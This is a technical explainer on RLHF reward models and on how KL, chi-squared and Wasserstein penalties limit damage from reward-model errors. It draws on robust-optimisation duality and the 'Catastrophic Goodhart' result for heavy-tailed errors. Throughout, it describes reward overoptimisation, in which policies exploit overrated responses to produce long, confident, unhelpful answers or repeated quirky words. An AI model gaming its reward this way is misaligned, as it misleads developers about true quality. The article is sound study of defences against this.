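# What the shape of a divergence penalty implies about which reward errors are tolerated

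## What are a reward model, a reference policy and a divergence penalty?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or good style. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions and collect human judgements of its responses. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its responses get high scores from the reward model. This score is the proxy reward, and the quality the developers want is the true reward. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the policy is the language model, and an action is a complete response to a prompt.

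### Reward models and their errors

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give either one a mark, so the data for a reward model usually consist of comparisons. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden score and that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(a rater prefers response 1 to response 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score 1 − score 2)))

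A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how reward models are usually built. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response, and train it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Only the differences matter, so adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices.

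The proxy reward of a response y is r̂(y), and its true reward is r(y). The reward error is e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y). *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses the same definition. A positive error means that the reward model overrates the response. Errors can do harm only when they differ between responses to the same prompt, because an equal error on every response leaves their ranking unchanged.

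Such errors tend to be worst on responses unlike the training data. Raters typically compare responses that the starting model produced, so the reward model has to extrapolate to any others. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a small example. Actions were points in a plane, which the starting policy drew from a bell-shaped distribution around the centre, and a tiny neural network learned rewards from pairs of these points. The network ranked such pairs well, but its accuracy fell quickly as training moved the policy away from the starting distribution, and the true reward rose for a while and then dropped. More data from the starting distribution would not have fixed this, because a network too simple to match the true reward everywhere will fit it best where the data lie.

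Language models show a similar pattern across datasets. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one collection of preferences and tested them on others of the same broad kind. A model that did well on held-out examples from its own collection was much less accurate on another. A weaker model had supplied the training labels, so the size of the drop may differ for models trained on human labels.

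Unlike in an ordinary forecasting problem, the policy determines which responses the reward model scores. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the misspecification "decision-dependent" because training changes the distribution of responses, and therefore where the reward model must extrapolate. Training also selects for overestimates of reward, because it makes overrated responses more common and underrated ones less common.

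Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy is a flawed measure of the true reward. Typical symptoms are long, confident, unhelpful answers, or rare words repeated because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

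The true reward can't be observed, so experiments on overoptimisation usually use a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and train smaller proxies on its choices. Using a setup of this kind, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that gold reward first rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) starts from this result.

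### The penalised objective

The common remedy is to charge the policy for moving. Let π₀ be the reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reward optimisation, and let D(π, π₀) be some measure of how far a new policy π has moved from it. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

E_π[r̂(y)] − β · D(π, π₀)

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. (In full, the objective also averages over prompts; a single prompt is enough to follow the argument.) The number β is the penalty strength. With a very large β, the policy stays at the reference, which rules out overoptimisation and improvement alike. With β near zero, the policy puts almost all its probability on whichever response has the highest proxy reward, and among many thousands of candidates the top scorer may well owe its place to an error.

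Some authors impose a hard limit on the divergence instead of a penalty. Aouad and colleagues maximise proxy reward while keeping the divergence below a limit K. For the convex divergences used here, if the limit is binding, there is generally a penalty weight β that leads to the same policy.

The reference policy matters because it marks the region where the reward model has data. Ackermann and colleagues tested this explanation on a summarisation task. They refitted the reward model with more weight on comparisons that resembled the current policy's output, and made the current policy the new reference. The share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the dataset's own summaries rose from 59.6% to 71.7%. Moving the reference while keeping the old reward model gave 67.5%, so about two thirds of the gain came from that change, which in effect loosens the penalty. Lowering β alone also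 helped, but less than the full method. These were single training runs with a small model.

### Three measures of movement

For each response, the density ratio L(y) = π(y) / π₀(y) compares its probability under the trained policy with its probability under the reference. A ratio of 4 means that the trained policy gives the response four times as often. The ratio also determines how much an error costs. Under a policy π, average proxy reward exceeds average true reward by exactly the average error, and

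E_π[e] = E_π₀[L · e]

so an error on a response counts L times as heavily after training as it did before.

Two of the three measures are f-divergences, which are built from L alone. An f-divergence is the average of f(L) over the reference policy, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, study the penalised objective for this whole family. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has f(L) = L log L, so it equals the average of log L over the trained policy. It is easy to estimate because training code already samples from that policy, and Lambert reports that it is still the usual penalty in 2026. The chi-squared divergence has f(L) = (L − 1)², so it is the average squared distance of L from 1 over the reference policy.

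The Wasserstein-1 distance differs in that it requires a distance between responses. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare the two distributions to piles of sand, one of which is reshaped into the other by moving probability between responses. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest possible total, over all moves, of the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves. When this distance is the penalty, λ denotes the penalty's strength.

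Take a prompt with three possible responses: A is short, B is of middling length and C is long. The distance from A to B is 1, from B to C is 1, and from A to C is 2. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training moves 0.3 of probability from A to C, so the new policy is 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the density ratios are 0.5, 1 and 4. With natural logarithms,

KL = 0.3 · log 0.5 + 0.3 · log 1 + 0.4 · log 4 ≈ 0.35

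chi-squared = 0.6 · (0.5 − 1)² + 0.3 · (1 − 1)² + 0.1 · (4 − 1)² = 1.05

Wasserstein-1 = 0.3 · 2 = 0.60

The table compares this with two variations. One moves the same 0.3 to B instead of C, and the other makes C rarer to begin with.

| Reference policy (A, B, C) | Probability moved | KL | Chi-squared | Wasserstein-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 from A to C | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
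| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 from A to B | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.6, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.3 from A to C | 0.86 | 9.15 | 0.60 |

When C becomes ten times rarer, the KL divergence grows about two and a half times and the chi-squared divergence nearly nine times. The Wasserstein distance does not change, because it depends on how far the probability moves and not on how rare the destination was. It also depends on how the designer defines distance. If C were A padded with filler, a designer who measured content instead of length might put C at distance 1 from A and B at distance 2. The Wasserstein entries in the first two rows would then swap, while the KL and chi-squared entries would stay the same.

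To see the effect of β in the same example, suppose that the reward model scores C one point above A and B, and that the penalty is KL. The best policy's probabilities are then the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(r̂/β) and rescaled to sum to one. C's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.11 when β is 10, to 0.23 when β is 1, and to above 0.999 when β is 0.1.

### Robust optimisation and the convex conjugate

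Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a branch of mathematics for making decisions when a probability distribution is known only roughly. Suppose a shop has to order newspapers before it knows the day's demand. It could estimate the distribution of demand from past sales and choose the order that does best on average, but that order may do badly if the estimate is off. Under DRO, the shop considers a set of distributions around its estimate, judges each possible order by the distribution that is worst for it, and picks the order whose worst case is best. Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of this newsvendor problem. In modern versions, the set often contains every distribution within a chosen KL, chi-squared or Wasserstein distance of the estimate. A distance of zero gives the ordinary problem of optimising for the estimate alone, and the choice becomes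 more cautious as the distance grows.

The choice of distance determines which distributions are in the set. As *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out, divergences such as KL exclude any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability under the estimate. A Wasserstein set can include such distributions if the new outcomes are close to ones already seen. The difference is smaller for language models, because they give every string of text some probability, however small.

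The tool that links penalties to worst cases is the convex conjugate. For a function f of one variable, it is

f\*(t) = the largest value of t·s − f(s) over all permitted s

If s is a quantity to produce, t the price per unit and f(s) the cost, then the conjugate f\*(t) is the best profit available at price t. For the chi-squared function f(s) = (s − 1)² with s at least zero, the profit is ts − f(s). Setting its derivative, t − 2(s − 1), to zero gives s = 1 + t/2 and a profit of t + t²/4. When t is below −2, the best choice is s = 0 and the profit is −1. For KL, f(s) = s log s − s + 1 is convenient, and it gives the same divergence as s log s because density ratios average to 1 under the reference. The best s is then exp(t), and the conjugate is exp(t) − 1.

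For reward errors, s is the density ratio of a response and t is its error divided by β, ignoring the condition that probabilities sum to one. The conjugate therefore measures how much the policy can gain from an error by moving away from the reference policy, after subtracting the penalty for moving. This is why a divergence penalty amounts to a guard against an adversary who picks the reward error.

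*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives an expansion of the conjugate for small t that depends on f only through its curvature at 1, up to terms smaller than t². Halving the chi-squared function gives it the same curvature as KL and makes its conjugate t + t²/2. At t = 0.1, both conjugates are 0.105 to three decimal places. At t = 5, the conjugate is 17.5 for the halved chi-squared function and 147.4 for KL. So the shape of the penalty hardly matters when reward errors are small relative to β, but it matters a great deal when they are large.

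The three responses also show why the amount of movement from the reference is a poor guide to safety. Compare the policy from the worked example, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, with one that moves probability from A to B until it reaches 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Both have a KL divergence of about 0.35 from the reference, so their KL penalties are about the same. If the reward model overrates C by one point, the average error is 0.4 under the first policy and 0.1 under the second. If it overrates B instead, the average errors are 0.3 and 0.69. The chi-squared penalty is 1.05 for the first policy and about 0.76 for the second. Which policy has the larger Wasserstein penalty depends on how the designer measures distance between responses. Two penalties can therefore permit the same amount of movement but protect against different reward errors. To compare them, we need to know how large the errors each one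 covers may be, how rare the responses with those errors may be, and where those responses may lie.

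## Why does a divergence penalty guard against errors in the reward?

After a training run, developers can measure the policy's average proxy reward and estimate its divergence from the reference policy, but they can't measure its average true reward. Convex duality gives a lower bound on the average true reward in terms of the average proxy reward, the divergence, and one number that depends on the reward error.

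### The central inequality

Averaged over the responses of a policy π, the definition of the reward error gives

E_π[r] = E_π[r̂] − E_π[e]

A useful bound on the last term has to hold for whatever policy training produces. The convex conjugate of the penalty, now taken over whole policies, supplies such a bound. Write it as

Φ(e) = the largest value of E_π′[e] − β · D(π′, π₀) over all policies π′

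The trained policy π is one of the candidates, so it can't beat the maximum:

E_π[e] − β · D(π, π₀) ≤ Φ(e)

Moving the penalty to the right-hand side bounds the average error by β · D(π, π₀) + Φ(e). Putting that bound into the first equation gives the central inequality:

E_π[r] ≥ E_π[r̂] − β · D(π, π₀) − Φ(e)

The first two terms on the right are the penalised objective that training maximises. Φ(e) doesn't depend on the trained policy, so every increase in the penalised objective raises a lower bound on the true reward by the same amount, even though the bound's exact value is unknown. The derivation uses only the definition of a maximum, so it holds for any divergence, for a half-trained policy and for a neural network that can't represent the ideal solution.

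The penalty strength β determines how much each error contributes to Φ(e). When β is zero, Φ(e) is the largest error on any possible response, so one severely overrated response makes the bound useless. As β grows, Φ(e) falls towards the average error under the reference policy. At intermediate values, a large error on an unusual response counts only to the extent that a policy could produce that response without a large divergence penalty.

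For the earlier prompt with three responses, if C scores 1, A and B score 0, and the penalty is KL with β = 1, the best policy raises C's probability from 0.1 to 0.232. Its penalised objective is 0.159. If half of C's one-point lead is error, Φ(e) is 0.063 and the inequality guarantees a true reward of at least 0.096. The actual true reward is 0.116. If the whole lead is error, Φ(e) is 0.159, and the guaranteed and actual true rewards are both zero.

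Developers often care less about the level of true reward than about whether training improved it. Subtracting the reference policy's true reward from both sides gives

E_π[r] − E_π₀[r] ≥ (E_π[r̂] − β · D(π, π₀) − E_π₀[r̂]) − (Φ(e) − E_π₀[e])

The first bracket is the gain in proxy reward after subtracting the penalty. The second is the most that any policy could gain from the error, also after the penalty, compared with staying at the reference. Training is guaranteed to help if the first is larger. When half of C's lead is error, the brackets are 0.059 and 0.013, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.046, and the actual improvement is 0.066.

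### The same calculation in robust optimisation

In the penalised form of distributionally robust optimisation, a planner computes the largest value of E_Q[ℓ] − β · D(Q, P) over all distributions Q, where ℓ is a loss and P is an estimated distribution. If ℓ is the reward error, P the reference policy and Q the optimised policy, this value is Φ(e). In the example of the shop ordering newspapers, Q was a shift in demand that the owner feared but didn't control. Here the developers cause the shift by training, and the worst-case distribution is the policy with the largest expected reward error after the penalty is subtracted.

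The change of roles leaves the mathematics intact, so DRO's duality theorems carry over. For an f-divergence, they replace the search over all policies with a search over one number, η. The density ratio L averages to 1 under the reference policy, so subtracting η from every error and adding it back afterwards changes nothing:

E_π[e] − β · D(π, π₀) = η + E_π₀[L · (e − η) − β · f(L)]

For each response, the expression inside the average is at most β · f\*((e − η)/β), by the definition of f\*. Hence, for every η,

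Φ(e) ≤ η + β · E_π₀[f\*((e − η)/β)]

Under mild conditions, the best choice of η turns this into an equality. The number η accounts for the requirement that probabilities sum to one, which the profit calculation for a single response ignored. With the KL penalty, f\*(t) = exp(t) − 1, and minimising over η gives

Φ(e) = β · log E_π₀[exp(e/β)]

The right-hand side is an average over the reference policy alone, so anyone who knew the errors on that policy's responses could estimate Φ(e) without training anything. A few rare responses with large errors might dominate the estimate, however.

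### A penalty and a hard limit

With a hard limit K on the divergence, the worst case is W_K(e), the largest average error of any policy within the limit. Every such policy π therefore has an average true reward of at least E_π[r̂] − W_K(e).

The central inequality connects the two approaches. Any policy inside the limit has average error of at most β · D(π, π₀) + Φ_β(e), where the subscript records the penalty strength. Since the divergence is at most K, this can't exceed βK + Φ_β(e). That holds for every β, so

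W_K(e) ≤ the smallest value of βK + Φ_β(e) over all β

According to Kuhn and colleagues, the two sides are equal for f-divergences if K is above zero, f is continuous at 1, and the worst case is finite. The β that gives the smallest value is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, which is the rate at which the worst-case error would rise if the developers loosened the limit slightly.

In the three-response example, suppose C is overrated by one point and K = 0.073. The worst policy inside the limit gives C a probability of 0.232, and the multiplier is 1. The sum βK + Φ_β(e) is also 0.073 + 0.159 = 0.232. If C is instead overrated by three points, the worst case under the hard limit triples, to about 0.70, because the permitted policies are the same as before. Under the penalty with β = 1, Φ(e) rises nearly sevenfold, to 1.07, because the policy can move further whenever the gain from the error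 exceeds the added penalty.

Keeping Φ_β(e) at or below b is the same as requiring W_K(e) ≤ b + βK for every limit K, so a larger worst case is acceptable farther from the reference. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (2019) describes a similar approach called soft robust optimisation, which bounds the worst expected cost over an infinite family of nested sets instead of a single set.

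The two approaches also respond differently to the scale of the reward. If the developers double every proxy score, the policy under a hard limit stays the same, while the penalised policy moves further, as if they had halved β. A given β therefore matches a given K only for a particular reward function. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the link between β and K in a related problem, robustness to corrupted observations. They treat a fixed penalty weight as a multiplier held constant, and adjust it during training instead.

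The correspondence between β and K can also be imperfect. *Robust Utility Maximization with Intractable Claims under Distributional Ambiguity* (2025) proves a duality between constrained and penalised problems for an investor, but some of its results weaken if the investor's utility function isn't concave. Language models pose a similar difficulty because the policies a neural network can represent don't form a convex set. The correspondence may then fail, but the central inequality still holds.

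### The worst-case reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning reached the same duality by treating training as a game. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a general version for policies that act over many steps. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often it visits each state and takes each action, with later steps counting for less. Their theorem covers any objective that is concave in the occupancy measure, apart from a mild continuity condition. For average proxy reward minus a convex penalty, it becomes

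best penalised proxy objective = the smallest value, over all rewards r′, of (best average reward attainable under r′) + Φ(r̂ − r′)

On the right, an imaginary adversary replaces the proxy reward with r′, chosen to minimize the best attainable reward plus Φ of the difference between the two rewards. The proof rewrites the penalty as the conjugate of its own conjugate, which introduces the adversary's reward. It then uses a minimax theorem to swap the order in which the policy and the adversary choose.

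Husain and colleagues also show that the best policy for the penalised objective is optimal, without any penalty, for the worst-case reward. For some function V of the state, an action's worst-case reward is V of the current state minus the discounted average of V over the next state. When a policy makes only one decision, such as choosing a complete response, there is no next state, so every response gets the same worst-case reward. If that is the true reward, all the differences between the proxy scores are mistakes.

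Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, had already found this flat worst case for single decisions with a KL penalty. In their game, the agent picks a policy, then an imaginary adversary subtracts an amount from each option's reward and incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with that amount. At equilibrium, every option is worth the same to the agent after the subtraction. The amounts subtracted differ from those below by at most a constant, which doesn't affect the policy. If the agent's objective has no KL penalty, the corresponding adversary can't change the rewards at all, so the agent hasn't prepared for any reward errors.

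Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe the adversary's options in more detail. They set the budget to zero and count a reward change as feasible if its conjugate is at most zero. Φ(e) then takes nothing away from the central inequality, and the policy's true reward is at least its penalised proxy objective. For KL, the condition is

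E_π₀[exp(e/β)] ≤ 1

Overrated responses raise this average above 1 and underrated ones lower it below 1, so the adversary can reduce the reward of some responses only by increasing the reward of others. A budget above zero only shifts the set, because adding a constant to every error adds the same constant to Φ(e).

For any given policy, Brekelmans and colleagues show that the most harmful feasible error is the gradient of the penalty. In other words, the error on a response equals the rate at which the penalty rises as the policy makes that response more likely. Under KL, this gives

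worst-case e(y) = β · log L(y)

In the worst case, the reward overrates a response by 1.39β if the policy has made it four times as common as it was under the reference, and underrates it by the same amount if the policy has made it four times rarer. The worst-case error is therefore largest for the responses whose probability has changed by the largest factor.

For the best penalised policy, the worst-case error also equals the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the state in which the policy takes it, and here both values include the effect of the penalty. With a single decision, the advantage is the proxy reward minus a constant, so the worst-case reward is again the same for every action. The equality needs a correction for actions that the policy never takes. Brekelmans and colleagues give an example with two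 actions and a penalty equal to half the chi-squared divergence, in which the policy always takes the same action. The worst-case rewards are 1.05 for that action and 0.95 for the other.

Policies were also trained in a small grid world, where the agent earned 5 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step into water. In one square next to the goal, the worst-case change lowered the reward for moving to the goal and raised the reward for moving towards the water. Stronger penalties protected the policy against larger changes but lowered the value of the penalised objective, and with it the guaranteed reward.

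### Two actions worked through

In one example from Brekelmans and colleagues, a policy chooses between two actions with proxy rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. The reference policy takes each action half the time, and the penalty is KL with β = 1.

The best policy's probabilities are proportional to 0.5 · exp(1.1) and 0.5 · exp(0.8), which normalise to 0.574 and 0.426. Its average proxy reward is 0.972 and its KL divergence is 0.011, so the penalised objective is 0.961.

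The worst-case errors are log(0.574/0.5) = 0.139 and log(0.426/0.5) = −0.161. The adversary subtracts 0.139 from the first action's reward and adds 0.161 to the second's. Both rewards are then 0.961, the value of the penalised objective. These errors just satisfy the feasibility condition, since the average of exp(0.139) and exp(−0.161) is 1.

Every policy earns 0.961 at those rewards, but the penalty helps when the adversary can choose a different error for each policy. The table gives the lowest average true reward that each of four policies can earn under errors in the same feasible set.

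| Probability of the first action | Average proxy reward | KL divergence | Lowest average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (reference) | 0.950 | 0 | 0.950 |
| 0.574 (best penalised policy) | 0.972 | 0.011 | 0.961 |
| 0.8 | 1.040 | 0.193 | 0.847 |
| 1 | 1.100 | 0.693 | 0.407 |

Each entry in the last column is the average proxy reward minus the KL divergence. A policy that always takes the first action has the highest proxy reward but by far the lowest floor. The adversary can overrate that action by almost log 2 and compensate by underrating the other, which the policy never takes. The penalised policy has the highest floor of any policy, but only by 0.011 over the reference policy, and most of the protection comes from staying close to the reference.

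### Entropy or divergence

Many reinforcement learning algorithms have no reference policy and instead add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this objective also equals a worst case over a set of rewards. In an appendix, they show that a larger entropy bonus makes the set of tolerated rewards smaller, a result they call somewhat surprising. Their theorem about changes in the environment's dynamics implies the opposite, and they recommend a larger bonus for more robustness to those changes.

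Brekelmans and colleagues attribute the puzzle to a constant. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards the uniform policy produce the same best policy, but with n actions the two objectives differ by β · log n. In the two-action example, the entropy objective is 0.961 + 0.693 = 1.654, which is more than either action's proxy reward. The true reward can reach this floor only if the true rewards are higher than the proxy rewards, so the set of tolerated errors excludes even an error of zero. Increasing β raises the floor, and fewer rewards satisfy it. With the KL penalty, the set always includes an error of zero and grows with β.

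The algebra supports Brekelmans and colleagues here. Both calculations are correct, but only the KL version measures robustness from a sensible baseline. The same policy can have two different tolerated sets because a tolerated set depends on both the floor and the policy's behaviour. Any claim that a policy is robust to some set of errors therefore needs to state the guaranteed reward.

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) starts instead with a set of possible rewards and derives the penalty that protects against it. For example, if the vector of reward errors can have any direction but only a limited length, the penalty is that maximum length multiplied by the length of the vector of action probabilities. The same method can also produce the KL penalty, but from a different set, which limits the error on each action separately and changes with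 the policy. For the two-action policy, the error is at most 0.139 on the first action and at most −0.161 on the second. The second action must therefore be underrated, which again rules out a perfect reward model.

The set in Brekelmans and colleagues is larger because it allows errors on different actions to offset each other. Both sets have the same worst case and hence the same penalty, so a penalty alone doesn't determine a unique set of tolerated errors. Derman and colleagues warn that the larger set may lead to more conservative policies when the solver is approximate. The conjugate gives the largest set for a given floor.

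The equivalence also saves computation. Derman and colleagues evaluated a fixed policy on a five-by-five grid with uncertain rewards and dynamics. Solving the worst-case problem at every step took 54.8 seconds, while the equivalent penalty gave the same values in 0.02 seconds. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the approach, using a similar conjugate to find which reward changes a bonus for visiting varied states guards against.

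### Limits of the guarantee

Errors outside the feasible set can push true reward below the penalised objective. In the two-action example, if the first action is overrated by 0.5 and the second has no error, the true rewards are 0.6 and 0.8. The penalised policy then earns 0.685, well below the penalised objective of 0.961. The central inequality still applies, and since Φ(e) is 0.281, the guaranteed level is 0.680. But the reference policy earns 0.700, so training has slightly reduced the true reward.

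Training can lower true reward even when the error is inside the set. With errors of 0.2 and −0.3, the true rewards are 0.9 and 1.1. The penalised policy earns 0.985, which is above its floor but below the reference policy's 1.000. The version of the inequality that compares the two policies allows for this loss. An error is "tolerated" if true reward stays above a stated level, which doesn't guarantee that optimisation was worthwhile.

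The adversary that chooses the reward model's errors is a mathematical device for finding the worst error in a set, and the theorems hold whether or not real errors resemble that one. A flat true reward would mean that the reward model had learned nothing about which response to a prompt is better. That is rarely plausible for a model that predicts held-out comparisons well, so the guarantee may be far too pessimistic. It may also be too optimistic if the developers assume that Φ(e) is small without evidence about responses that the reference policy seldom produces.

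In a small experiment, Husain and colleagues used an algorithm with an entropy bonus to train policies for two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot called HalfCheetah. They made poor behaviour look better than it was by adding about 5 points to every pendulum reward of −5 or below and about 3 points to every HalfCheetah reward of zero or below. They then measured how the policies did on the original reward. A moderate bonus gave better results than none on both tasks, but performance fell when the bonus's weight reached 1 on the pendulum or 2.5 on HalfCheetah. This fits the idea that a penalty can limit the damage from overrated behaviour, but the distortions were fixed in advance, so the experiment didn't test the worst case in the theorem.

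Better performance with a penalty also doesn't prove that the penalty guarded against reward errors. Husain and colleagues point out that such penalties can make an objective smoother and training more stable, and their theorem covers neither effect. An entropy bonus also encourages exploration. Ortega and Lee started from another motive, which was to account for the effort of processing information when an agent can't examine every option.

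Wang and colleagues call a KL penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the policy's movement without correcting the faulty proxy. They would rather improve the reward signal, and they cite large reasoning models that others trained successfully without a KL term. But at least one of those projects used rule-based rewards, and a rule that checks a final answer is probably less error-prone than a learned model of human preferences. Such successes are therefore weak evidence about the value of a penalty in RLHF. The central inequality does support Wang and colleagues' main point, because a better reward model reduces Φ(e) directly and raises the guarantee without restricting the policy.

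*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) also models an adversary, but places the uncertainty on the reward itself by letting the adversary change the believed distribution of each response's reward. The KL coefficient in that problem limits how far the beliefs can change, and it need not equal the β that limits how far the policy moves.

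## Which reward errors does a KL penalty tolerate?

Under a KL penalty, the reward error e affects the central inequality only through the average of exp(e/β) over the reference policy's responses. That average depends mostly on how quickly large overratings become rare. It is finite at any penalty strength β if the errors have Gaussian tails, but infinite at every penalty strength if the tails are heavy enough.

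### The exponential moment

The search over η gave Φ(e) = β · log E_π₀[exp(e/β)]. Write Z for the average in this formula, and let π_e be the reference policy reweighted towards overrated responses:

π_e(y) = π₀(y) · exp(e(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives e(y) = β · log Z + β · log(π_e(y)/π₀(y)). Averaging this over the responses of any policy π and rearranging gives

E_π[e] − β · KL(π, π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π_e)

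The first term on the right is Φ(e), and the left-hand side equals it only when π = π_e. For any other policy, true reward exceeds the guaranteed level by exactly β · KL(π, π_e). In the three-response example where half of C's lead is error, true reward exceeds the guaranteed level by 0.020, which is the divergence between the trained policy and the policy that would exploit the error most.

The average of exp(e/β) is called an exponential moment. Keeping Φ(e) within a budget b means keeping this moment at or below exp(b/β). Responses overrated by t or more each contribute at least exp(t/β), so

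P_π₀(e ≥ t) ≤ exp(−(t − b)/β)

With β = 0.5 and a budget of b = 1, at most 1.8% of the reference policy's responses may be overrated by 3 points or more, and at most 0.034% by 5 points or more. With β = 0.25 and the same budget, the limit for 5 points falls to about one in nine million. The limit shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each time the overrating threshold t rises by β. Meeting the limit at every t is necessary but not quite sufficient, because overratings of all sizes add to the same average.

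Underrated responses can only lower the exponential moment, so they never reduce the guaranteed level of true reward, but they can still make training counterproductive. If β = 1 and the reward model underrates half of the reference policy's responses by 10 points and scores the rest correctly, Φ(e) is −0.69 and the mean error under the reference is −5. The inequality for improvement subtracts the difference, 4.3 points, because the policy may move away from good responses that the reward model underrates.

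### Gaussian errors and the square-root bound

If the errors under the reference policy follow a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance s², the exponential moment is exp(m/β + s²/(2β²)). The conjugate is then

Φ(e) = m + s²/(2β)

The policy that exploits these errors most has a mean error of m + s²/β and a KL divergence of s²/(2β²). With s = 1 and β = 0.5, its mean error is 2 points above m and its penalty is 1, so Φ(e) is 1 point above m. Halving β doubles the gap between Φ(e) and m, and doubling s quadruples it, so an estimate of s helps in choosing β.

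Real errors needn't be exactly Gaussian. They are sub-Gaussian with parameter s if, for every number t,

log E_π₀[exp(t(e − m))] ≤ s²t²/2

For example, any error that always lies between −M and M satisfies this with s = M. Setting t = 1/β gives Φ(e) ≤ m + s²/(2β), and hence

E_π[e] − m ≤ β · KL(π, π₀) + s²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β, including values that the developers didn't use in training. The right-hand side is smallest at β = s/√(2 · KL), which gives

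E_π[e] − m ≤ s · √(2 · KL(π, π₀))

Gaussian errors can reach this limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the same inequality for the reward itself, and Aouad and colleagues derive it similarly. The bound rises steeply near zero, so a KL divergence of only 0.02 allows an excess error of 0.2s.

Exponential tails are an intermediate case, which a KL penalty tolerates only if it is strong enough. Suppose the probability of an error above t is exp(−t/c) for positive t. The exponential moment is then 1/(1 − c/β) when β is above c, and infinite otherwise. With c = 1, the mean error is 1, and Φ(e) is 1.39 at β = 2 and 2.64 at β = 1.1. At β = 1 the moment is infinite, so there is no guarantee.

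The table shows the most the average error can rise above its reference mean for three error distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1. In the third, the probability of an error above t eventually falls like 1/t³.

| Distribution of the error | KL = 0.5 | KL = 2 | KL = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Exponential | 1.36 | 3.51 | 10.44 |
| Power law | no limit | no limit | no limit |

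For tails between Gaussian and exponential, Mroueh's bound adds a term proportional to the KL divergence itself. Mroueh presents this as an opportunity, since the reward can improve more when it has heavier tails under the reference policy. However, heavy tails in the reward error also allow more damage.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves an extreme version of it for KL penalties. The paper defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a. Power laws and lognormal distributions are examples. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any ε above zero, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the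 original below ε.

The proof moves a little probability very far out. Choose a distant threshold t and raise the total probability of values above it to c/t, without changing their relative frequencies. Those values all exceed t, so they add at least c to the mean. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · log(1 / P(e > t))

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t. The KL penalty therefore shrinks to zero as t grows, while the gain in the mean stays at c or more.

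An error that is always at least 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t³ has a mean of 1.5. If a new policy raises that probability to 10/t, then at t = 1,000 it produces errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred instead of one time in a billion. The mean error rises to about 16.5, for a KL divergence of 0.15. At t = 1,000,000 the mean error is still about 16.5, but the divergence is only 0.0003. At that divergence, the mean of a Gaussian error with the same standard deviation could rise by at most about 0.02. A chi-squared penalty would limit the effect of the power-law error, because the error's variance is finite.

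The result also applies to language models because they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of complete responses therefore corresponds to some token-by-token policy. If the true reward is light-tailed but the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Their true reward stays close to the reference policy's, because a light-tailed quantity can't change much over so small a divergence. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation barely improves the true reward, however high the proxy reward gets.

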